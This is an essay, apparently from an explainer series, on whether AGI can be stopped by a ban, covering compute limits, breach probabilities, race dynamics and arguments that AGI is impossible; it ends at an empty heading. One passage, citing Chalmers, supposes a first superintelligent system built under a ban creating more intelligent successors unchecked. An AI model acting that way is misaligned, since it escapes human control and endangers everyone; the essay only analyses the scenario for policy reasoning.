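# Can AI development be stopped for good? How to judge whether AGI is inevitable

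## What a halt would be, and what "inevitable" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across essentially all cognitive work, including reasoning, writing, planning, learning and designing. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies openly aim to build one or both, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and members of the public want them stopped. A common reply is that stopping them is futile because research will continue somewhere, in secret if necessary, and someone will eventually build AGI. Other people hold that AGI cannot be created at all, that civilisation will break down before anyone creates it, or that a ban could last. People in this debate often argue about different things, partly because "stop" and "inevitable" each cover several claims that need different evidence.

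### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as a set of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers give the network a task, such as predicting the next piece of a text, and score its attempts. A training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. The trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, but producing it requires industrial-scale facilities.

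Developing a leading AI system requires chips above all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the stage that uses the most computing is pre-training, in which the model takes in a large share of the text on the internet. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Post-training then uses less computing and a great deal of human labour to make the model good at particular kinds of task. The chips, data and specialists needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

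Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Aguirre put the leading models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

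Another unit, the H100-equivalent, measures the capacity to do this work. It equals one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a real run gets 40 per cent of that, one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents or nearly eight years on 1,000. Most plans for a ban begin with chips, and the draft treaties set limits in these units, because the number of chips limits how fast a developer can finish a large run.

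The training compute needed for a given capability does not stay fixed, though. Any improvement in methods that lowers it is called algorithmic progress. A method that halves the requirement cuts the 1,000-chip project from eight years to four without any new chips. Capability has also come to depend less on training alone, because developers now get large gains by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Aguirre therefore wants legal caps on running models as well as on training them.

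Know-how also spreads through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation can spread capabilities quickly, even from models whose weights stay private, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because the stronger model must already exist. This distinction matters a good deal for a ban, since catching up with an existing model costs much less than going beyond it.

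### Slowing down, pausing, halting, giving up

Slowing down means that development continues at a slower pace. A pause is a stop with a set or expected end. An indefinite halt lasts until stated conditions are met, which may never happen. Giving the technology up forever means that no condition would restart development. A ban is a legal prohibition, with no end date, on developing more capable general AI. Governments could use a ban to carry out an indefinite halt or to give the technology up forever.

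Recent proposals fall at different points on this range. The open letter of 2023, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes in a draft bill, proposed a pause, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is a clear example of a call for an indefinite halt. It supports a prohibition that would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would "permanently ban" superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has safety rules in place (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).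 Even the permanent ban could end, since a later Congress can repeal any statute.

People don't always use these terms this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for an "indefinite pause" on the biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. This would be a halt because it has no expected end, but it would not apply to smaller runs.

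The labels matter because people carry evidence from one kind of stop to another, where it seldom fits.

Take slowing down. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed too; Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* records the remark. It is some evidence that a slowdown could find support within the industry. It is weak evidence about a stop, because a company that slows down can go on improving its products and a company that stops cannot. (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did say, a month earlier, that he would support a pause if everyone else paused. That is a different commitment, from a different man.)

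Pauses are a poor guide to halts for a similar reason. When OpenAI suspended some of its training for a few weeks in 2026, it kept its staff, chips and customers, and it expected to resume. We can learn little from that pause about whether dozens of governments could hold every developer back for decades while chips improve and researchers look for other work.

People can support a halt without wanting it to be permanent. The Future of Life Institute's statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. Someone who is eager for superintelligence but wants it made safe first could sign it in good conscience.

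People also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a temporary halt would be as hard to enforce as a permanent one. On the panel where Hendrycks spoke, Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, answered that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Over a long enough period he may have a point. If science and chip-making keep advancing, a forbidden system becomes easier to build each decade, so inspectors must watch ever smaller facilities, or governments must hold back much of science as well. But a training run that needs 100,000 chips requires a large facility, so a fifteen-year ban might be enforceable without that much surveillance even if a three-century ban is not.

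### Three strengths of "inevitable"

In its strongest and proper sense, "inevitable" means that someone will eventually build AGI, whatever path events take and whatever governments prohibit. A single credible path on which nobody ever builds AGI is enough to refute this claim. But the claim sets no date, so experience can hardly count against it. Even if a ban held for sixty years, a believer could say that someone would build AGI later.

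A weaker claim is that AGI is very likely unless the major powers adopt a strong ban. People who want a ban can accept this claim without contradiction, and it is much of their reason for wanting one. Aguirre writes that superintelligence is "rapidly approaching on our current path, but is far from inevitable".

The claim that AGI is likely on present policy is weaker still. Forecasts are usually about this claim. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two well-known forecasters' estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI progress feeding on itself) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent and Ege Erdil at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it plausible that progress to 2030 slows, continues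 at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. None of these judgements shows what would happen under an enforced ban.

The claim that AGI is very probable is easily confused with the claim that a ban would be useless. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone building AGI this century is 95 per cent without a strong ban and 40 per cent with one, and that governments have a one in four chance of adopting the ban. The overall chance of AGI is then 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 81 per cent. AGI is very probable on these figures, even though a ban would cut the chance of it by more than half, from 95 to 40 per cent.

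Prominent people in the industry accept the weaker claim but reject the strong one. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and in the same post urged his colleagues to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

### Whether AGI already exists

By late November 2026 the leading models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *AI #195* describes them as level on one broad index of capability, with Fable slightly ahead on another. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations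 behind the proof-checking software certified it a day later. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and no human fully understands it yet.

Some people think this level of ability, or a good deal less, is already AGI. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, declared in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither offered a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Hodak also counts today's models as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does offer an argument, which Musser (2026) lays out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because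 predicting text well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. On this view, AGI arrived several years ago at a low level and has been improving since.

Musser also spoke to two pioneers of the field who disagree. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less reading than a person does, whereas current models train on the whole internet. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra does his work faster but does nothing he could not do himself, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports an exchange about the Riemann proof. Elon Musk greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that fully autonomous driving still does not exist, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

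Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to settle it by measurement. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, split human cognition into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now out of date, but a model can still excel at one ability and lack another entirely. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human cognition as the standard because it is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

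The most useful recent evidence on whether AGI has arrived may be an informal test. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 a range of long assignments before its release and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. It produced a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students and an economics paper better than he expects from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with new analysis and never cut anything. Its first attempt at a literature course was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect the problem. Mollick's standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. By the broader standard of matching people across essentially all cognitive work, AGI has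 not quite arrived, but it is close enough that reasonable people can disagree about whether it has.

If AGI has already arrived, as some say, nobody can prevent it, and the question becomes whether anyone can prevent something more capable. Most of the reasoning still applies, since a stronger system also needs chips, compute, methods and people. But lawmakers would also have to deal with existing models. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, and legal definitions may cover more than their drafters intend. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. If Huang is right, the ban would cover a product already on sale. The wording may change, since the sponsors had not released the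 full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Four ways AGI might never arrive

For the inevitability claim to be true, every one of these has to fail. Anyone who denies it needs only one to succeed.

1. It cannot be created. Some obstacle keeps machines below the human level however much effort people spend, and a ban would be harmless and beside the point.
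2. Civilisation ends first. War, disease or some other collapse destroys the industry that makes advanced chips, and nobody ever rebuilds it.
3. People choose not to build it. Those who could do so decide that it is not worth the cost or the danger, and nobody has to force them.
4. A ban holds against those who would. Some states, companies or individuals still want AGI, and enforcement stops them year after year, for as long as they want it and have the means to try.

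## The argument that AGI will be built despite any ban

The case for inevitability comes in pieces, mostly from texts older than today's AI industry. Together they make an argument with five premises.

1. AGI is possible. No law of nature rules it out, and sustained effort could produce it.
2. Science and technology keep advancing, because nothing destroys civilisation for good.
3. General progress makes AGI easier to build, even while nobody works on it openly.
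4. Some company, state or individual always wants AGI enough to try.
5. In any given year a ban might fail to stop such an attempt, and over enough years even a small chance of failure grows into a near certainty.

If all five premises hold, someone will eventually build AGI, even if governments ban it. People who think machines can never match us reject the first premise, and people who expect a final collapse reject the second. The dispute about bans is mostly over the other three.

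### Whether people build whatever they can

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A capability here is something people become able to do, by whatever technical route. The condition concerns development in general, so the conjecture would still apply under a ban that stopped AI research but left physics, medicine and chip-making alone.

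Bostrom suggests that people might reach a capability they had neglected either indirectly, through some other technology, or directly, if better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". For AGI, the easy route would mean using far less hardware. If better methods cut the training compute a thousandfold, a project that would otherwise take 100,000 chips could need only 100.

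Bostrom offers this as a conjecture and names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never achieve it. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though science continues. A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture to prove that a ban must fail assumes what is in dispute. Bostrom also gives a weaker version, in which people obtain *most* of the important capabilities in the long run, and AGI could be among those they don't. The historical record is hard to use as evidence here because it mostly leaves out technologies that nobody pursued.

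### Chalmers's defeaters and Harris's two doors

David Chalmers (2010) makes a more careful claim in *The Singularity*, that there will be AI of at least human level "before long, absent defeaters". He takes "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

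Chalmers's definition of a defeater is narrower than it looks, because it doesn't include everything that could stop AI from arriving. If it did, his claim that AI will arrive unless there are defeaters would be true by definition. Instead, he claims that people have or will have the capacity to build AI, and that only misfortune or deliberate choice can keep them from using it.

Chalmers sorts defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters include a general reluctance to build AI and active prevention by "legal, financial, and military means", that is, a ban. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but he mildly doubts that a ban could be permanent, saying it is "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". People who quote him for the view that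 AI is coming tend to drop his qualification about defeaters. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, keeps it, calling superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable" and adding that how likely it is depends on how likely the defeaters are.

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, dropped the qualification about human choice almost entirely. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has millions of views, Harris (2016) asked his audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, computer hardware and software stop getting better. Behind the other, people keep improving intelligent machines until they build one smarter than themselves. Harris thought progress would stop only if something destroyed "civilization as we know it", such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid.

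Harris bases the conclusion on three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will continue to improve their machines, and human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. A ban would target the second assumption, which Harris defends by arguing that intelligence is valuable because we need it to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand economies. He concludes that "there's no brake to pull".

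Harris's two doors leave out a world in which people keep improving chips, medicines and narrow AI but stop short of general systems. The value of intelligence is also only part of what motivates people. Harris spends most of the talk arguing that these machines could destroy us, which is a strong reason to stop. If he persuaded enough people of the danger, his assumption that they will keep going would look much weaker.

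### Why someone would keep trying

People were debating whether a technology can be given up before the current AI boom. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He said his unease began when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. According to a news summary from IATP, a policy institute, Joy saw the "only realistic alternative" as relinquishment, meaning limits on the development of such technologies.

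Kurzweil shared much of the fear and rejected the remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, made three objections to giving up whole fields.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known argument, from 2000, is that a prohibition would "only push these technologies underground", where development would continue without ethics or regulation and the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise. He also called relinquishment "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, since their competitors would carry on. Finally, he thought a field such as nanotechnology could not be separated from the rest of industry and stopped, because it grows out of a general trend towards making things smaller, across many projects with different aims, rather than a single programme that could be cancelled. In The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003),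 he said more bluntly that these technologies "cannot be stopped".

The claim that development would go underground fits some technologies better than others. Kurzweil worried about pathogens that could be made in a routine biotechnology laboratory, which is small enough to hide. A developer who needs 100,000 chips for a month would find it harder to hide. A hidden project also has no customers to pay for the chips, and it has to recruit specialists without telling them much. Development might continue underground, but Kurzweil gives no reason to think it would continue near its old pace. His objection would be stronger if the training compute for AGI fell far enough to fit in an ordinary building.

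Kurzweil did accept some prohibitions. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler founded to promote nanotechnology. Researchers would agree not to develop physical machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, but would continue their other work. It is debatable whether a ban on AGI would be broad or fine-grained in this sense. Recent proposals exempt narrow models and most smaller training runs, so they leave much of the field unrestricted. But developers reach more general AI by improving the same methods that make a better coding assistant, which is Kurzweil's point about entanglement. Much depends on whether lawmakers can define a limit that inspectors can check.

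The philosopher Max More, who also answered Joy, called relinquishment unworkable and ethically appalling in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He said that in practice it would bring authoritarian control and still fail. Those two objections need separate answers. Heavy surveillance is a drawback of a ban, and possibly reason enough to reject one, but it also makes a breach less likely.

Competition also pushes states and companies to adopt a powerful technology whether or not they want it. If the technology brings wealth or military strength, those that adopt it take markets and territory from those that refuse it on principle, or frighten them into copying. After several rounds of this, most of the surviving states and companies are adopters, even if nobody decided that the world should have the technology.

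Chalmers heard this reasoning when he gave a talk at West Point, the American military academy. He discussed with cadets and staff whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first.

The West Point reasoning is about one country holding back alone. Competition favours the adopter only while rivals cannot bind one another. If the major powers jointly impose sanctions on anyone who builds AGI, or destroy their data centres, a country that builds it will lose more than it gains. Competition is therefore good evidence that AGI is likely without a strong agreement, but weaker evidence that an agreement must fail. It would still tempt a state to break an agreement if that state expected to lose anyway or thought it could finish before the others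 reacted.

### What "given enough time" assumes

Even a very good ban might fail in some year, and this is where the argument turns to arithmetic. Let *p* be the annual chance of breach, the probability that in a given year someone builds AGI despite the ban. The ban gets through one year with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is the same every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the ban gets through *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

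1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

| Annual chance of breach | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |

If *p* stays fixed above zero, the chance of a breach approaches 100 per cent over time. People who say that someone will build AGI "given enough time" are relying on this result, whether or not they state it. But the time needed can be very long. At 0.1 per cent a year, it takes almost 700 years for a breach to become more likely than not. A government that wants to protect people now alive and their grandchildren could think a ban with those odds well worth having, even if it agreed that the ban would eventually fail.

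The argument's weak point is its assumption that *p* stays fixed. If *p* instead starts at 1 per cent and falls each year by 2 per cent of its value (to 0.98 per cent in the second year, about 0.96 per cent in the third, and so on), the annual chances add up to a finite total, 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5. The probability that no breach *ever* happens is then roughly e^−0.5, or 61 per cent, which leaves only about a 39 per cent chance that one ever does. Most of that risk comes early, with about 35 per cent in the first century and only four more percentage points in all the centuries after it.

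The annual chance of a breach, *p*, has to fall fast enough for a breach to be avoidable. Suppose *p* is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third, and so on. It shrinks towards zero, but the sum of these fractions grows without limit, so a breach is certain eventually. The chance that one has happened is 50 per cent after a century and 91 per cent after a thousand years. In general, if every annual chance is below 100 per cent, a breach is certain if the chances add up to infinity and avoidable if their sum is finite.

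Harris makes a related mistake when he says the rate of progress does not matter because any progress is enough to reach the goal. Progress can continue every year without ever reaching AGI, for example if researchers each year cover half the remaining distance to some point short of it.

Those who believe AGI is inevitable can fairly reply that *p* is more likely to rise. On Bostrom's reasoning, general progress makes a forbidden technology easier to build. If *p* starts at only 0.1 per cent but grows by 2 per cent of its value each year, the chance of a breach is 27 per cent within a century and 93 per cent within two. But *p* could also fall, because inspectors may get better at their work, the people who know how to train frontier models will retire, and a generation may grow up that regards building AGI as a crime. Whether *p* will rise or fall cannot be calculated from the formula,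 because it depends on what happens to chips, methods, inspection and political will under a ban that no government has yet tried.

We also don't know what *p* is, and this uncertainty can greatly change the long-run figures. Suppose someone thinks a ban is equally likely to be leaky, with a 1 per cent chance of breach each year, or tight, with a 0.01 per cent chance. The average is about 0.5 per cent, and putting that into the formula gives a 99 per cent chance of a breach within a thousand years. The correct figure is about 55 per cent, because a tight ban would probably still be intact. A century without a known breach would cut the probability that the ban is leaky from 50 to 27 per cent, but only if people would have known about any breach, and a covert project would try to hide it.

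A single breach would make the inevitability claim true, but it need not end the ban. Authorities might find the system within days, switch it off and carry on enforcing the law, and most supporters of a ban would count that as a success. Chalmers gives a reason not to rely on that outcome. He considers a system more intelligent than any human that is determined to create still more intelligent successors. If other systems of that level already exist, they might keep it in check, but the first of its kind may well succeed, and a system built under a ban that had worked until then would be the first.

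### Whether the belief makes itself true

Critics argue that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling. A researcher who thinks AGI is coming regardless may decide that refusing to work on it would only change who builds it first, and take the job. A government that thinks so has little reason to spend years negotiating a treaty. Each of these decisions makes a ban less likely, which gives others more reason to think AGI is inevitable. The cadets and staff at West Point reasoned similarly. Aguirre, who proposes a way to prevent AGI, insists that people still have a choice and calls the present "a fork in the road".

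A small example shows when believing that a race to AGI is unstoppable can cause one. Suppose a government scores the possible outcomes at 10 if nobody builds AGI, 4 if it builds AGI itself (whether or not its rival does too), and 0 if only the rival builds it. Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds. Holding back scores 10 × (1 − *q*) on average and building scores 4, so holding back is better as long as *q* is below 60 per cent. Two governments with these preferences could both hold back indefinitely or both race, depending on what each expected of the other. If both were convinced that the race was unstoppable, each would expect the other to build AGI and would therefore build it too.

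If the other scores stay the same but a government gets 12 for being the only one with AGI, building is the better choice whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Reassuring each government that the other will hold back would not stop either from building, so they would need penalties and inspections that made building less attractive. The charge that pessimism about a ban is self-fulfilling is therefore strongest if the leading governments fear AGI more than they want a monopoly on it, while the pessimism is more reasonable if they want the monopoly more.

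People who think that stopping is practically impossible believe the governments are in the second situation. They argue that companies and states can choose freely among actions that preserve their profits and power, but almost never act against those interests. They point to climate change, where decades of scientific warnings have slowed the growth of emissions without ending it. They think humanity makes great sacrifices only when it is close to certain of disaster, and there is no such certainty about AI. Some researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent still want to go ahead.

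The comparison with climate change is only partly fair. To end emissions, billions of people have to change how they heat their homes, travel and eat, while only a few companies can currently train a frontier model, and they need large facilities to do it. Defenders of the impossibility view answer that the remaining steps to AGI may not require anything so easy to monitor. If they are right, the comparison becomes much stronger, but their argument then depends mostly on the technology and rather little on human greed. Their point about certainty is harder to answer, because governments would have to keep accepting a large and definite loss to avoid a harm whose probability experts dispute.

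If the critics are right, whether a prediction about AGI comes true depends partly on how people respond to it. That does not show that AGI can be stopped. But if AGI arrives *because* people thought it inevitable, it would not have arrived had they thought otherwise, so the strong form of the inevitability claim would be false.

### What forecasts of arrival leave out

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". His caution about the near term now looks excessive. A number of this kind also leaves a lot out. Suppose a panel of experts puts the chance that someone will build AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent and gives 2050 as the median year if someone does.

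Together, the experts' two figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). That is a chance of roughly 2.1 per cent a year until 2050 and 2.2 per cent a year from then until 2100. The panel's answers therefore resemble the constant-*p* model, with *p* about twice the 1 per cent in the table.

Using that value as the annual chance of breach would be a mistake, because the experts are estimating whether AGI will arrive in a world that might or might not ban it, and their figure combines both possibilities. In the earlier illustration, the overall chance was also about 80 per cent, even though a strong ban cut the chance of AGI from 95 per cent to 40. Experts who thought a ban would make no difference could give the same figure, so a government deciding whether to adopt one would need to know which view the experts held.

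The remaining 20 per cent is just as mixed, covering worlds where AGI is impossible, civilisation collapses, people decide against building AGI, a ban holds, or AGI arrives in 2130.

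## Whether AGI can be created at all

AGI can be inevitable only if it is possible, and some philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists say that it isn't. Some of their arguments would rule out AGI in any machine, others only in digital computers, in systems that learn from data, or in today's language models.

If no machine could have general intelligence, the claim that AGI is inevitable would be false. A proof that digital computers cannot have it would have nearly the same effect, although someone might one day build another sort of machine. A proof that machines cannot gain general intelligence by learning from data would refute the claim only if no other method worked, and people could still try to write the program by hand or copy the structure of a brain. A proof that language models cannot have general intelligence would not refute the claim, because developers could use another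 method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, sorts sceptics by the obstacle they see. Some think no program could produce human-level language. Others think a program could, but would take far too long to run. Still others think a neural network could do it, but could never learn to from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments, including some that sound more sweeping, concern learning. These arguments depend on the learning method and the data, both of which can change.

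### What the human brain proves

The human brain is a physical object that reads, plans, designs and learns. If thinking is a physical process, then physics permits general intelligence, and it is hard to argue that no physical device could ever have it.

The existence of the brain does not prove that a digital computer can do what a brain does. The usual argument that it can relies on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one cannot meet his standard exactly. If he is right, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Many physicalists accept the principle, but it is a conjecture. The simulation would also need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Most people who expect AGI assume that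 a much coarser description of what the brain does will be enough, which may be true but does not follow from the existence of brains.

Even if AGI is possible, we may not be able to find a design for it. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that explaining the mind from the brain could be impossible in principle, even if everything mental is physical. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) extends this argument to matching behaviour with brain measurements, which neuroscientists have found difficult for nearly two centuries. If these barriers are real, reverse-engineering the brain might never succeed.

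People can build things they cannot explain, as they do with frontier models, and evolution produced the brain without understanding anything. However, evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years of animal life to work with. Engineers have far less time, but they can choose what to try next and copy whatever already works.

### Gödel's theorem and digital computers

The oldest mathematical argument against thinking computers starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards.

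Gödel's method applies to any program that derives theorems from a fixed set of axioms, handles enough arithmetic and never contradicts itself. It constructs a sentence that amounts to "this program never proves this sentence". If the program proved the sentence, the sentence would be false, and the program would contradict itself. So the program never proves the sentence, and the sentence is true. Lucas argued that a human can see that it is true, though the program cannot prove it. Because the construction works for any such program, he concluded that the mind is not a program.

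Penrose concluded that human thought relies on some physical process that no digital computer can imitate. If such a process exists, engineers might someday build a device that uses it.

The best reply is that the human knows less than Lucas supposed. The human can see only that the sentence is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove that too. To know something the program can't prove, the human would have to know that the program is consistent, and nobody could tell this by inspecting a program complex enough to match a mathematician. Even short lists of axioms have fooled experts. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. The theorem covers systems that never contradict themselves, so it may also not apply to a program that makes mistakes and corrects them, as people do.

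The Gödel argument against AGI also has a simpler problem, which is that AGI has to match people across cognitive work, and hardly any of that work depends on proving one's own Gödel sentence.

*Paradigms for computation*, an online essay, says it is too early to declare Lucas and Penrose empirically wrong but takes computers' progress in mathematics as a strong sign that they are. The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a striking example of that progress, but it doesn't test their argument directly. Software has checked the proof against a fixed set of axioms, so a computer could in principle have found it by listing every possible proof, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that computers could do this. The result is stronger evidence against a looser idea that made their argument attractive, that good mathematics needs a kind of insight computers lack.

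### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), AI company founder Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can only partially model complex systems such as the brain, which constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They conclude that no program can reproduce what a brain does. They think the mind is entirely physical and describe their position as a strict materialism. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument.

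*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), a later paper, contains the fullest statement of the formal argument, which relies on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper uses an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a gambler who wins half the time loses 10 per cent of their wealth every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average result of staking $100 is about $13,000, because a few gamblers win enormous amounts, but the typical result is about 52 cents.

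Machine learning developers expect a model's average error in use to be close to its average error on the training examples. Statistical theory supports that expectation only if the training examples and the later uses come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their environment are non-ergodic, so the future always contains situations that no sample of the past represents. If they are right, a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error in use.

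However, a system can work without a mathematical guarantee that it will. Someone who learned to drive in Madrid has no such guarantee of coping with a Norwegian winter, but may cope perfectly well. Whether AGI is possible also depends on what it would have to do. Taking part in a complex system is much easier than forecasting it. To hold a useful conversation, an AI has to answer sensibly whatever the other person says, but it doesn't need to predict the whole exchange or copy any particular brain.

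Landgrebe and Smith also accept that people cope with non-ergodic surroundings "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. So a finite physical object can cope without a complete mathematical model of the world. They would answer that a computer can only run models, which a brain does not do at all. The question is then whether some computable procedure can do what a brain does, and the unpredictability of the environment does not settle that.

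### The argument from living agency

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that only living agents can have general intelligence. An organism has to keep itself alive, which gives it goals of its own. It notices affordances, the psychological term for whatever in its surroundings could help or hinder those goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a paint tin or wedge a door, and nobody can list all its uses, because new ones appear with new situations and purposes. They argue that an algorithm can deal only with possibilities someone has defined in advance, and conclude that AI research cannot reach true AGI as long as it relies on algorithms.

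A program can discover a use for an object without being given a list of uses, though. In 2019 OpenAI published research in which software agents learned to play a simulated game of hide-and-seek by trial and error. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, a trick the researchers had not planned. Roli and his co-authors could object that the rules of the simulation fixed every possible move beforehand. They would then have to explain why the laws of physics do not also fix every possible move an organism can make.

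The argument about goals is an even weaker reason to think AGI is impossible. A system that takes its goals from its users could match people at all cognitive work without wanting anything for itself. And if general intelligence did require a body that maintains itself, someone might try to build an artificial one.

### The Ingenia theorem

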